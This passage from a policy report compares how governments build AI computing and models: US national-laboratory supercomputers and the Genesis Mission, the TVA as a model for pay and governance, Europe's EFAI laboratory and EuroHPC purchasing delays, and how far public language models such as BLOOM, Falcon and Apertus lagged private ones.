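Even so, a purchase can be slow, as it was for El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons. The Energy Department requested proposals for a group of new machines in April 2018. In August 2019 it announced a $600 million contract with Cray, which HPE soon bought, for delivery in late 2022. Livermore named AMD as the chip supplier in March 2020 and moved delivery to early 2023. Installation began in July 2023. El Capitan ranked first in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in November 2024, and Livermore formally dedicated it in January 2025.

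The contract therefore took 16 months, and getting the machine running at full scale took another 63. Only the first 16 months were purchasing delay in the usual sense. Livermore had ordered a machine whose main chip did not yet exist, because a laboratory that buys several years ahead gets more performance for its money and some say in the design. This suits weapons simulation, where programs stay in use for decades, but an AI developer that waited that long would fall far behind. Between the contract and the first Top500 result, OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to o1, which could solve hard competition mathematics.

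El Capitan was a success by its own standards, and it still ranked second in the world in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The laboratories can evidently run computers as large as anyone's, but an AI developer would need the laboratories to buy differently.

### The partnership machines

In October 2025 the department tried a faster method. On the 27th it announced a $1 billion deal for two AMD machines at Oak Ridge. The larger, Discovery, is due in 2028 and followed a conventional competition that Oak Ridge had opened in 2024. The smaller, an AI cluster called Lux, was to be running in early 2026, and the Department of Energy (2025) credited a "new public-private partnership model" for the speed. The next day the department announced two machines for Argonne, Equinox and Solstice, in partnership with Nvidia and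 Oracle.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI processors | Contract or announcement | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 | August 2019 | Late 2022 | Topped the Top500 in November 2024 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 4,000 | October 2025 | Early 2026 | Opened to users in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 | October 2025 | First half of 2026 | Still in planning in June 2026 |
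| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | October 2025 | No date | Still in planning in June 2026 |

With Lux, the government traded machine time for capital. AMD supplied nearly all the components and part of the money, and Oak Ridge operates the machine. Half of its capacity goes to federal research and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Neither side has said how much it contributed, and it is unclear from the announcements who owns the hardware. The department did not name any rule it had waived. Lux does not appear to have gone through a public competition like Discovery's, and AMD's contribution reduced the money needed from Congress.

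Lux still opened roughly eight months late. By July 2026 AMD was expecting funded projects to start in October, and the machine opened on 16 November. But that was under 13 months from announcement to first users, which is very fast for a national laboratory. Lux was faster than El Capitan in large part because AMD's chips were already in production. But xAI, which also bought existing chips, installed about 25 times as many in 122 days.

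Lux is also small for AI work. It offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight processors, so the government's half comes to about 14 million GPU-hours. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours, on older Nvidia chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. Lux's newer AMD chips are about two and a half times as fast on paper, so the government's half could train roughly one such model in a year if it did nothing else, and that model would be more than two years out of date.

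Argonne's partnership has gone less well. According to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*, construction of Equinox was supposed to begin immediately, and the machine was due in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* page still described Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

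In July Argonne asked companies how they could help build and finance a centre with 100,000 processors. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, ten times El Capitan's price. The article does not mention Solstice, but the site, size and main supplier are the same, so this is probably the same project, still in need of funding nine months after its announcement. Private investors would want a return, most likely from selling or reserving capacity, which would leave less for public use.

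A smaller Argonne machine, Tara, which has 2,688 Nvidia chips, has started running, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*. Argonne got it through an existing partnership with Nvidia and HPE, so the new model may matter less than having a willing supplier and a project small enough to pay for.

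### What the Genesis Mission has built

Lux is the first large addition to federal computing for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. People have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project from the start, but so far the money has gone to many separate research teams.

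The department announced $320 million for AI capabilities and automated laboratories in December 2025. By July 2026 it had allocated another $250 million to 278 teams, and in October it added $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. If these sums don't overlap, they total about $730 million, some of it for multi-year work.

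The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The July and October money averages about $1.4 million per project. The subjects include fusion plants, rare-earth metals, chip design and the tuning of particle accelerators. Spreading money this widely may be a good way to fund science, since nobody knows in advance which field AI will help most, but a frontier model needs most of the money and machines to go to one team.

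About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These are commitments rather than spending, and it is unclear how much of the agencies' share is new money. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

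Congress has been less generous than the White House wanted. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow roughly $468 million for Genesis across three offices. In late November the laboratories were still funded at the previous year's levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". At the Senate's figure, paying for the first phase of Argonne's proposed centre would take almost 13 years of Genesis money.

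The mission has also built a software platform, which the department showed in a recorded video in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Researchers sign in once to reach laboratory data, computing time and a "Model Access Gateway", where they can choose and use an AI model. In the video, the department promised "No waiting on procurement". This is a sensible way round the buying rules, because the department arranges access once and hundreds of teams can use it. But the most capable models on offer come from private developers.

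Genesis trains its own models, mostly for particular sciences. The president's order calls for training scientific foundation models on federal data. These are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field. One of the first projects on Lux will produce such models for materials and manufacturing. Argonne also has a language model called AuroraGPT. Its service for researchers offers AuroraGPT alongside open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Even Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers.

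Nobody has asked the laboratories to try to reach the frontier, so it would be unfair to call this a failed attempt. Gil complains in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI, when "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". Still, the laboratories have had more freedom over pay and purchasing than any agency, along with some of the world's largest computers. They have decided that using private general-purpose models makes more sense than competing with them, and given their budget, they are probably right.

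### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Unlike the laboratories, the TVA does not depend on Congress for money every year. Congress created it in 1933 as a federal corporation, and since 1959 its power system has funded itself through electricity bills and bonds. The TVA supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven states. Nine part-time directors, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, choose its chief executive.

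The Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA's) statute exempts it from the usual federal pay scales. Its board approves a pay plan based on a yearly survey of what private firms, publicly owned utilities and governments pay for similar work. The plan can also take account of experience, location and the difficulty of recruiting. The TVA can pay salaries above level IV of the Executive Schedule ($197,200), which is a hard ceiling for most civil servants, if the board approves them.

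Jeff Lyash, chief executive until April 2025, received about $10.5 million in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 50 times the civil service cap. Only a small part of that was salary. The TVA has no shares to give, so it relies on cash incentives and deferred payments, some of which depend on results over several years. It has defended his total pay as being in the bottom quarter for comparable companies. This system lets it hire executives from industry. Lyash had run Ontario Power Generation, a large Canadian utility, and his predecessor, Bill Johnson, had run Progress Energy.

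A chartered AGI developer could copy this method, but pay would depend on which employers it was compared with. If the statute required the board to survey universities and national laboratories, researchers would earn about what they earn at Livermore. If it named OpenAI and Anthropic, the survey would include shares, and the developer would need to offer a cash equivalent. Milestone bonuses could replace some of the shares' value, but they would have to be enormous to match the recent growth of Anthropic's shares.

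The TVA's pay has attracted political attacks. In August 2020 President Trump called Lyash's pay "ridiculous", put it at $8 million and said that $500,000 would be enough. The board kept its legal power to set pay and did not cut Lyash's to anything near that figure. Trump also removed the chairman and another director over the TVA's plan to outsource technology jobs to companies that used foreign workers on temporary visas, and the TVA dropped the plan in less than a week. That quick reversal is worrying for an AGI developer, because so many leading AI researchers were born abroad.

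Trump intervened again in 2025, after Tennessee's two senators complained that the board was moving too slowly on new nuclear plants. He removed two directors in the spring and a third in June. Vacancies had already reduced the board, and from April until the Senate confirmed new members in December it had too few directors to make major decisions. Meanwhile, the TVA kept generating electricity. An AI developer in the same position could keep running its existing models, but if it needed board approval for a new cluster, a nine-month delay would set it back about 11 points on the Epoch index.

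The charter offers little protection against this. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the TVA's first chairman in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Congress could write stronger protection into a new statute, for example by allowing removal only for misconduct, but the courts have recently been sceptical of such limits on the president.

Congress can also take back the freedom to set pay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered mortgage companies under government control since 2008, got permission in 2015 to pay their chief executives up to $4 million. Congress imposed a $600,000 cap that November. The companies later moved some of their chief executives' duties to better-paid presidents, and their regulator's inspector general said this circumvented the cap. The public notices a chief executive's salary more than anyone else's, so a developer might keep its freedom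 to pay researchers if it paid its chief executive modestly.

A charter could therefore fix the pay problem on paper and exempt purchasing from federal rules, although the TVA's statute still requires it to advertise most contracts. Neither change would help much without capital. Congress has limited the TVA's debt to $30 billion since 1979, about five times the $6 billion first phase that Argonne has proposed. Investors lend to the TVA because millions of households have almost nowhere else to buy electricity. A chartered AGI developer would have no such customers at first, so it would have to compete with OpenAI and Google for sales or return to Congress for money.

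## The European Future AI Initiative: shared public computing and a new laboratory

Several governments could start a public developer together by lending it time on computers they already own. That is the plan for the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Élysée, the French president's office, says in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) that the laboratory will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university has.

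### Cash, machines and engineers

The founders put the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of that over five years. They include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The seven countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years.

The private pledge averages €160 million a year. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that it combines funding, computing time and engineering help, and that the founders have not said how much cash the laboratory will receive. The laboratory can pay salaries only from the cash portion. If that were half the pledge, it would cover about 60 people a year at $1.5 million each, OpenAI's average stock compensation.

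AMD has a commercial reason to give machines and engineers instead of cash. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips first, so a laboratory that published good code for AMD's chips would make those chips easier to sell. Oak Ridge got its Lux supercomputer sooner through a similar exchange, and the arrangement is acceptable in principle, but it would leave the new laboratory better supplied with processors than with money to hire people.

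The governments' share is less definite. The Élysée says the countries are "planning" to provide the hours, while *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a report in the Polish newspaper Super Express, says they are still analysing whether they can. According to Libnanews, the launch document does not specify how many hours each country would provide or which machines they would come from.

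It is also unclear whether the hours count towards the €1 billion. If they made up the roughly €200 million not covered by the private pledge, each of the 500 million hours would be worth about 40 cents, but renting a modern AI processor cost roughly $2 an hour or more in 2025. At €2 an hour, the public computing would be worth €1 billion over the five years, more than everything the companies have pledged. It may therefore be the largest contribution to EFAI, although it is still only planned.

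### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

A year has 8,760 hours, so the planned allocation equals

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400

processors running day and night. A private cluster of 200,000 processors, the size Colossus reached in 2025, provides about 1.75 billion GPU-hours a year, more than 17 times as many.

The value of an hour of computing time depends on the processor. Axner (2026), in a presentation for EuroHPC, listed 30,324 AI processors in service and 27,104 on the way. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers. The processors in service were Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 and AMD's MI250X. The A100 dates from 2020 and does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100 in the arithmetic that developers usually use for training.

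Suppose that all the hours were on H100s, and that training used 40 percent of each chip's theoretical speed, which is a typical figure for a large run. Each chip would then do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a year's allocation would come to

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

That is enough to train about three models like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or one if EFAI used A100s. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used around 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and is already well over a year old. Even if EFAI spent its whole allocation for a year on one model, it would use less than a third of that computing. These are upper limits, because developers also need a great deal of computing for experiments.

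EuroHPC has ordered an AMD supercomputer called LUMI-AI for Kajaani, Finland, which should have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI machine there (Hart, 2026, *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). One of its processors would do in an hour what an A100 does in several.

The other problem is whether the hours can go into a single training run. In ordinary training, thousands of processors work on copies or parts of the same model, each handling different data, and exchange corrections every few seconds. This requires very fast connections, normally within one building. Processors split between Finland and Italy would spend much of their time waiting for each other's corrections. Researchers have trained models across distant sites by exchanging corrections less often. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect did so with a model of 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth of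 the size of Meta's largest Llama.

European projects already have this difficulty. OpenEuroLLM (2025), an EU-funded effort to build open language models, announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain. The Finnish machine has AMD processors and the others have Nvidia's, so the team needs software that works on both. GPU-hours split this way are much better suited to training many small models than a single large one.

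For a large run, EFAI would need a long reservation on one machine. The best existing candidate is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. EFAI's allocation would take up half of JUPITER all year, or all of it for almost six months. Climate scientists, physicists and other AI researchers also want that time. Axner reports that EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours (a node usually contains several processors) to 2,334 projects since the end of 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. Giving one laboratory the equivalent of a fifth of EuroHPC's present and planned AI processors would be a big change from that practice. The seven countries could, however, also supply hours from national machines outside EuroHPC.

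### Who would own the laboratory and set its pay

The plan would have one body supply the computing and another do the research. The participating states would form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal body that the EU created in 2022 so that three or more member states could run digital projects together. The consortium would pool the states' computing time, along with time on machines that the EU shares. It would also be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing among them.

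EFAI aims to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, each of the seven countries must complete its national procedure for joining, the Commission must approve the consortium, and the bodies in charge of shared European computers must allocate computing hours. The founders then need to set up the company and appoint its director. The Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals it can influence, but it has little influence over the national procedures. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will advise on the choice of director, the first research topics and the rules for using public computing. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Society, and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS.

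The founders have not announced salaries. The company's management would normally set them, and its employees would not be civil servants, much as at an American laboratory run by a contractor. The states could still hold pay down, either as the company's owners or through conditions on their grants.

Germany, for example, generally bars organisations that depend mainly on federal grants from paying their staff better than comparable federal employees. In 2012 parliament allowed the Max Planck Society and similar institutes to pay scientists above that limit if the extra money comes from private sources. It loosened the rules again in 2023 for SPRIND, a federal agency that funds risky inventions.

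The same approach would suit EFAI, because most of its pledged money is private. Adding €200,000 a year to the salaries of 100 researchers would cost €20 million, an eighth of the companies' annual pledges. A European university could not match the resulting salaries, though OpenAI easily could. Salaries must be paid in cash, however, so whether EFAI can use this approach depends largely on how the pledges are split between cash and machine time, which has not been disclosed.

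Like the TVA, a non-profit has no shares to offer. The founders hope that the research will lead to start-ups, and researchers could perhaps own part of the companies that grow out of their work. That would help attract researchers, but it would also give successful ones a financial reason to leave the laboratory. Start-ups also usually want to keep their methods secret, which is in some tension with the founders' promise of open science. Libnanews notes that the founders have not yet chosen the licences for the laboratory's published results and models.

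### The larger "CERN for AI" proposal

People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states jointly own and fund. People have since used the phrase for quite different plans. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used it for a set of large data centres that companies and scientists would share. EFAI is closer to CERN itself, because it is supposed to have its own researchers and a common programme.

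The most detailed version came from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, which published *Building CERN for AI* in January 2025. The paper estimated that the institution would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing. It proposed salaries that could compete with industry. It also proposed letting programme directors start and stop projects on their own judgement, much as they do at DARPA, the American military research agency, so that member states would not have to negotiate every decision.

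That comes to at least €10 billion a year, more than 60 times EFAI's private pledge and not far below the about €13 billion annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's entire research programme. The cost helps explain why governments did not adopt the plan.

The money would have bought far more computing than EFAI has. The Commission now expects seven large data centres, which it calls gigafactories, to cost just over €30 billion together. In its original plan, each had about 100,000 AI processors. If that is still roughly right, €35 billion would have bought about 800,000 processors, or fewer after salaries and electricity. Even 500,000 would be more than 40 times the number that EFAI's hours are equivalent to. With that many, a European laboratory could at least have attempted a model as large as those American companies train.

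Even with enough money and good pay, the laboratory would have lacked CERN's advantages. No company is building a larger collider than CERN's, so physicists who want to work on the world's largest have to go there. AI researchers can go to Google or Anthropic instead, and those companies would have kept growing while the member states set up the laboratory.

### How long European purchases take

EuroHPC buys computers jointly with the countries that host them. It selects a site, agrees terms with the host, invites bids and signs a contract. The EU usually pays up to half the cost. According to Axner's figures, it contributes exactly half of the €567.8 million programme for the largest machines.

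EuroHPC chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER in June 2022, invited bids in January 2023 and signed the contract that October. Jülich housed the machine in prefabricated containers to save construction time. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, inaugurated it in September 2025, 39 months after EuroHPC chose the site. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after EuroHPC invited bids, and GPT-5 a month before the inauguration.

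| Machine | Bids invited to contract | Contract to opening |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (United States) | 16 months | 63 months |
| JUPITER | About 9 months | 23 months |
| LUMI-AI | 15 months | 10 to 16 months, as promised |

JUPITER was delivered quickly for a public supercomputer, and much more quickly than El Capitan. But EuroHPC has not become steadily faster at delivering machines, as LUMI-AI shows. Hart dates LUMI-AI's tender to May 2025 and its €387.8 million contract to 31 August 2026, with delivery due by the second half of 2027. Just the 15 months between tender and contract correspond to about 18 points of progress on the Epoch index.

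The gigafactories are moving even more slowly. Von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for them in Paris in February 2025, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. The fund was to pay for four sites, each with about four times as many chips as the AI centres Europe was then building, according to Infostart's *Brutális pénzeket pumpál MI-fejlesztésbe az unió* (2025). The Commission called for tenders on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months after the announcement. At the speed xAI claims, it could have built the first half of Colossus four times in that period. By the time of the call, the plan had grown to seven sites, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the financing is up to €10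 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors.

The delay was partly due to the EU having to amend EuroHPC's founding regulation before it could support projects of this kind. National budgets were another obstacle. In March 2026 EAIF (2026), which represents European AI companies, complained that the timetable required large contributions from governments that had already settled their budgets for the year. It suggested more flexible ways for countries to pay, and wanted the computing reserved for European users, above all start-ups, smaller firms and research institutions.

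EU competition rules also restrict the aid that national governments give to particular companies, so a host country must not appear to be choosing the winner. EuroHPC JU warns in its guidance that if a country limited its support to a gigafactory on its own territory, it would gain some control over which kinds of consortium receive money, and the support could then count as national aid. Each host country must also send its own letter of commitment, even for a shared project. The restriction on aid prevents favouritism, but it also means that finance ministers must promise large sums with little say over who gets them.

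EFAI avoids most of this by borrowing time on machines that exist or that EuroHPC has already ordered, so it could start without buying any processors. Slow purchasing would still affect it, because the age of its computers would depend on how quickly other bodies replace them. A finished gigafactory would help a great deal, because its 100,000 processors could deliver EFAI's whole yearly allocation on one site in about six weeks.

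### Beyond large language models

EFAI proposes to work on models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. It does not plan to build a European ChatGPT. A model of the physical world predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as a robot arm pushing a cup. The director will decide which projects come first. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as working on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. This makes it sound more like a competitor to OpenAI than the founders' account does.

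One reading is that the founders have sensibly avoided a race they would lose. With the equivalent of 11,400 processors, EFAI would probably spend its first years producing worse versions of models that already exist. Public supercomputers have already been used to train two publicly funded language models, BLOOM and Apertus. Finding new methods can take much less computing. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight processors, or fewer than 700 GPU-hours. EFAI's yearly allocation would be enough to repeat that training run more than 140,000 times.

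Europe is also still pursuing language models. At the same summit, the French developer Mistral AI and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, agreed to develop computing capacity for leading AI models, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). If a private company is already trying to catch up, a public laboratory may be more useful working on something else.

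The less favourable reading is that EFAI has given up on the frontier and is presenting this as a scientific choice. The most capable systems are still built around large language models, which have kept improving quickly. Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. European companies and ministries already depend on foreign language models. EFAI would do little to reduce that dependence while itworked on a better model of the physical world, which might take ten years or never arrive.

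EFAI also has competitors in its chosen field. Google DeepMind builds models of the physical world, and so does AMI Labs, the Paris start-up of Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. His company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, which weakens the claim by EFAI's founders that such work is too long-term for private investors. AMI Labs can also offer shares to researchers in Paris, one of the cities where EFAI wants to recruit.

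Finding a new method first would not be enough to keep EFAI at the frontier. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built GPT on it. If EFAI published a better design, a company with 200,000 processors could copy it within weeks and train a much larger model. EFAI might need such a company to show that the design worked, since many ideas that look good in small experiments stop helping in large ones. This would matter less if EFAI's goal were to advance science or create start-ups, as its founders mostly say it is.

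The favourable reading is more convincing for a laboratory of this size, but the governments chose that size. The EU is prepared to put up to €10 billion of public money into gigafactories that private consortia would run, and one of those sites could provide almost nine times EFAI's planned computing. If member states wanted a public developer at the frontier, they could reserve a gigafactory for it, though they would still have to fund its researchers and wait for the site to be built.

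## Publicly funded language models: how far behind they were and where their makers went

Governments have already paid to train several large language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and China's science ministry support, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. An international collaboration trained BLOOM on a French state supercomputer in 2022. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon-180B in September 2023, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025. Falcon-180B was within a year of the best private models. Wu Dao 2.0 and BLOOM were probably a year or more behind, and Apertus was probably about two and a half years behind.

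### Estimating the lag

Nobody has tested all four models on one scale. A rough way to estimate each model's lag is to find the earliest private model that did about as well on the same kind of test and count the months between the two releases. Test conditions vary from paper to paper, and one test covers only part of what a model can do. Companies also hold finished models for months before releasing them (seven for GPT-4), so the true lags are probably longer than these estimates.

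In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Under a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, for BLOOM.

| | Wu Dao 2.0 | BLOOM | Falcon-180B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2021 | July 2022 | September 2023 | September 2025 |
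| Main funder | Beijing and the Chinese state | French state (computing), Hugging Face (engineers) | Abu Dhabi government | Swiss federal institutions |
| People | About 100 scientists | Hundreds of contributors | 14 authors | About 100, with a core team of 17 |
| Parameters | 1.75 trillion, few of them active at once | 176 billion | 180 billion | 70 billion |
| Training data | 4.9 terabytes of text and images | 366 billion tokens | 3.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
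| GPU-hours | Not published | 1.08 million | About 7 million | About 6 million |
| Operations | Not published | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Best model known then | GPT-3 | PaLM (Google) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| Level reached | GPT-3 at best | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 to PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| Lag in months | 12 or more | 25 | 4 to 9 | 30 to 33 |

The estimate that Wu Dao was 12 months behind is little more than a guess. It assumes that Wu Dao wrote as well as GPT-3, and the academy never published results broad enough to check. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), the academy said that its model had equalled or beaten the best results on nine benchmarks, but several of those tests involved images, and the rivals included OpenAI's image systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes Wu Dao as ten times the size of GPT-3.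 That comparison means little because Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of them.

BLOOM is better documented. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that the project began when GENCI, the agency that owns France's national research supercomputers, granted it time on one called Jean Zay. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered as participants, and hundreds of them contributed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, employed many of the main engineers, so the French state's funding went more to computing than to staff.

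On HELM, Stanford's comparison of language models, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3, which was two years older. It trailed newer models, including a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. HELM used only English tasks, though, and BLOOM's makers had designed it for 46 human languages.

Falcon did much better. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Falcon's developers (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) wrote that it came close to PaLM 2 Large, a Google model only four months older, and called it one of the three best language models in the world. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Falcon scored about 70 percent, the same as GPT-3.5, which was nine months older. GPT-4 scored 86 percent. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, users preferred GPT-3.5 to Falcon's chat version, so Falcon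 was probably closer to nine months behind than four.

Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, called it a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model", according to Swisscom (2025), the state-controlled telephone company. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, compared the model only with other open-weight models. Its chat version scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, again the level of GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 77.6 percent, between GPT-3.5's 57 and GPT-4's 92. When Apertus came out, GPT-3.5 was 33 months old and GPT-4 was 30 months old.

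The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes it as version 1.0 with further training, which for the 70-billion-parameter model meant another 2 trillion tokens. The new version accepts images, handles much longer documents and can reason before answering. The team released it without benchmark results, so its lag is hard to estimate. The reasoning mode may have helped a good deal, but 13 percent more training data would not by itself close a two-year gap. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

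### What held them back

Less compute is the obvious cause of the lag, and the compute gap has widened. Google used about six and a half times as much compute for PaLM as the BLOOM team had. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about five and a half times as much for GPT-4 as went into Falcon, and xAI used about 74 times as much for Grok 4 as went into Apertus. Compute for the largest of these European public runs grew 17-fold from BLOOM to Apertus, while compute for the private runs grew about 200-fold from PaLM to Grok 4.

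Part of this was a choice. The Apertus team trained on Alps, a Swiss machine with 10,752 Nvidia processors that could supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year if nobody else used it. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. After engineers fixed a faulty driver and moved the data to faster storage, the machine ran steadily on up to 4,096 processors. The GPU-hours that the European Future AI Initiative hopes to receive each year would cover about 16 runs of this size.

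The French grant was large enough to pay for a considerably better model than BLOOM, but the team lacked a better training method. In February 2023 Meta reported that a 13-billion-parameter version of its first Llama model, trained with about a fifth of BLOOM's compute, beat GPT-3 on most tests. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, the month training began, Google's DeepMind published evidence that about 20 was best. The BLOOM team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated data, but by then it could not change the model's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times as much text as the team had collected.

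Several private laboratories made the same mistake. But a company with its own computers can start again the next month, while a team with a fixed grant of computing time has to keep its first design.

Apertus allows a closer comparison, because Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters and trained on about the same number of tokens. Before any tuning for conversation, the two models score about the same on general language tests (67.5 percent for Apertus and 67.3 for Llama), but Llama leads on MMLU by 75.9 percent to 65.2. The gap is larger after tuning. Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024 as a retuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, averages 74.3 percent on coding and mathematics, while Apertus averages 54.4.

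Meta presented Llama 3.3 as roughly equal to its own largest model, which it had presented as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. If Apertus had been as good as Llama 3.3, it would have been about 16 months behind when it was released, so about half its lag had causes other than compute. The comparison favors Apertus's critics, because Meta had also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones.

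Legal limits on data are one possible cause. The Swiss team left out every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling, including copies saved before the owner opted out. Members of the same group tested the effect of this rule in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by training small models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the excluded pages. They found no significant loss of general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised subjects such as medicine when large publishers were excluded. They warn that the result might not hold for larger models or if more owners opt out. The test did not measure the effect of excluding pirated books, which some companies have used. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books.

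The duty to publish everything seems to hold a model back less. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is as open as Apertus and took about a fifth of the compute. It scores 77.9 percent on MMLU, eight points more than Apertus. But on a multilingual version of the exam, Apertus leads by 62.7 percent to 61.3. The Swiss team gave about 40 percent of its training text to languages other than English, while OLMo's makers concentrated on English. Some of Apertus's apparent lag on the English test therefore comes from serving speakers of languages such as Romansh and Yoruba, which is a reasonable aim for a public body.

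The remaining causes are too few people and too little time. Most of Apertus's competitors had an extra stage of training in which they practised problems whose answers a program can check. Apertus had not yet done this, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues name it as a likely reason for the model's weak mathematics and coding. The core team had 17 people, mostly from the two universities, while Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 contributors. A larger team could have worked on tuning during the main training run.

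### Falcon and the limits of good pay

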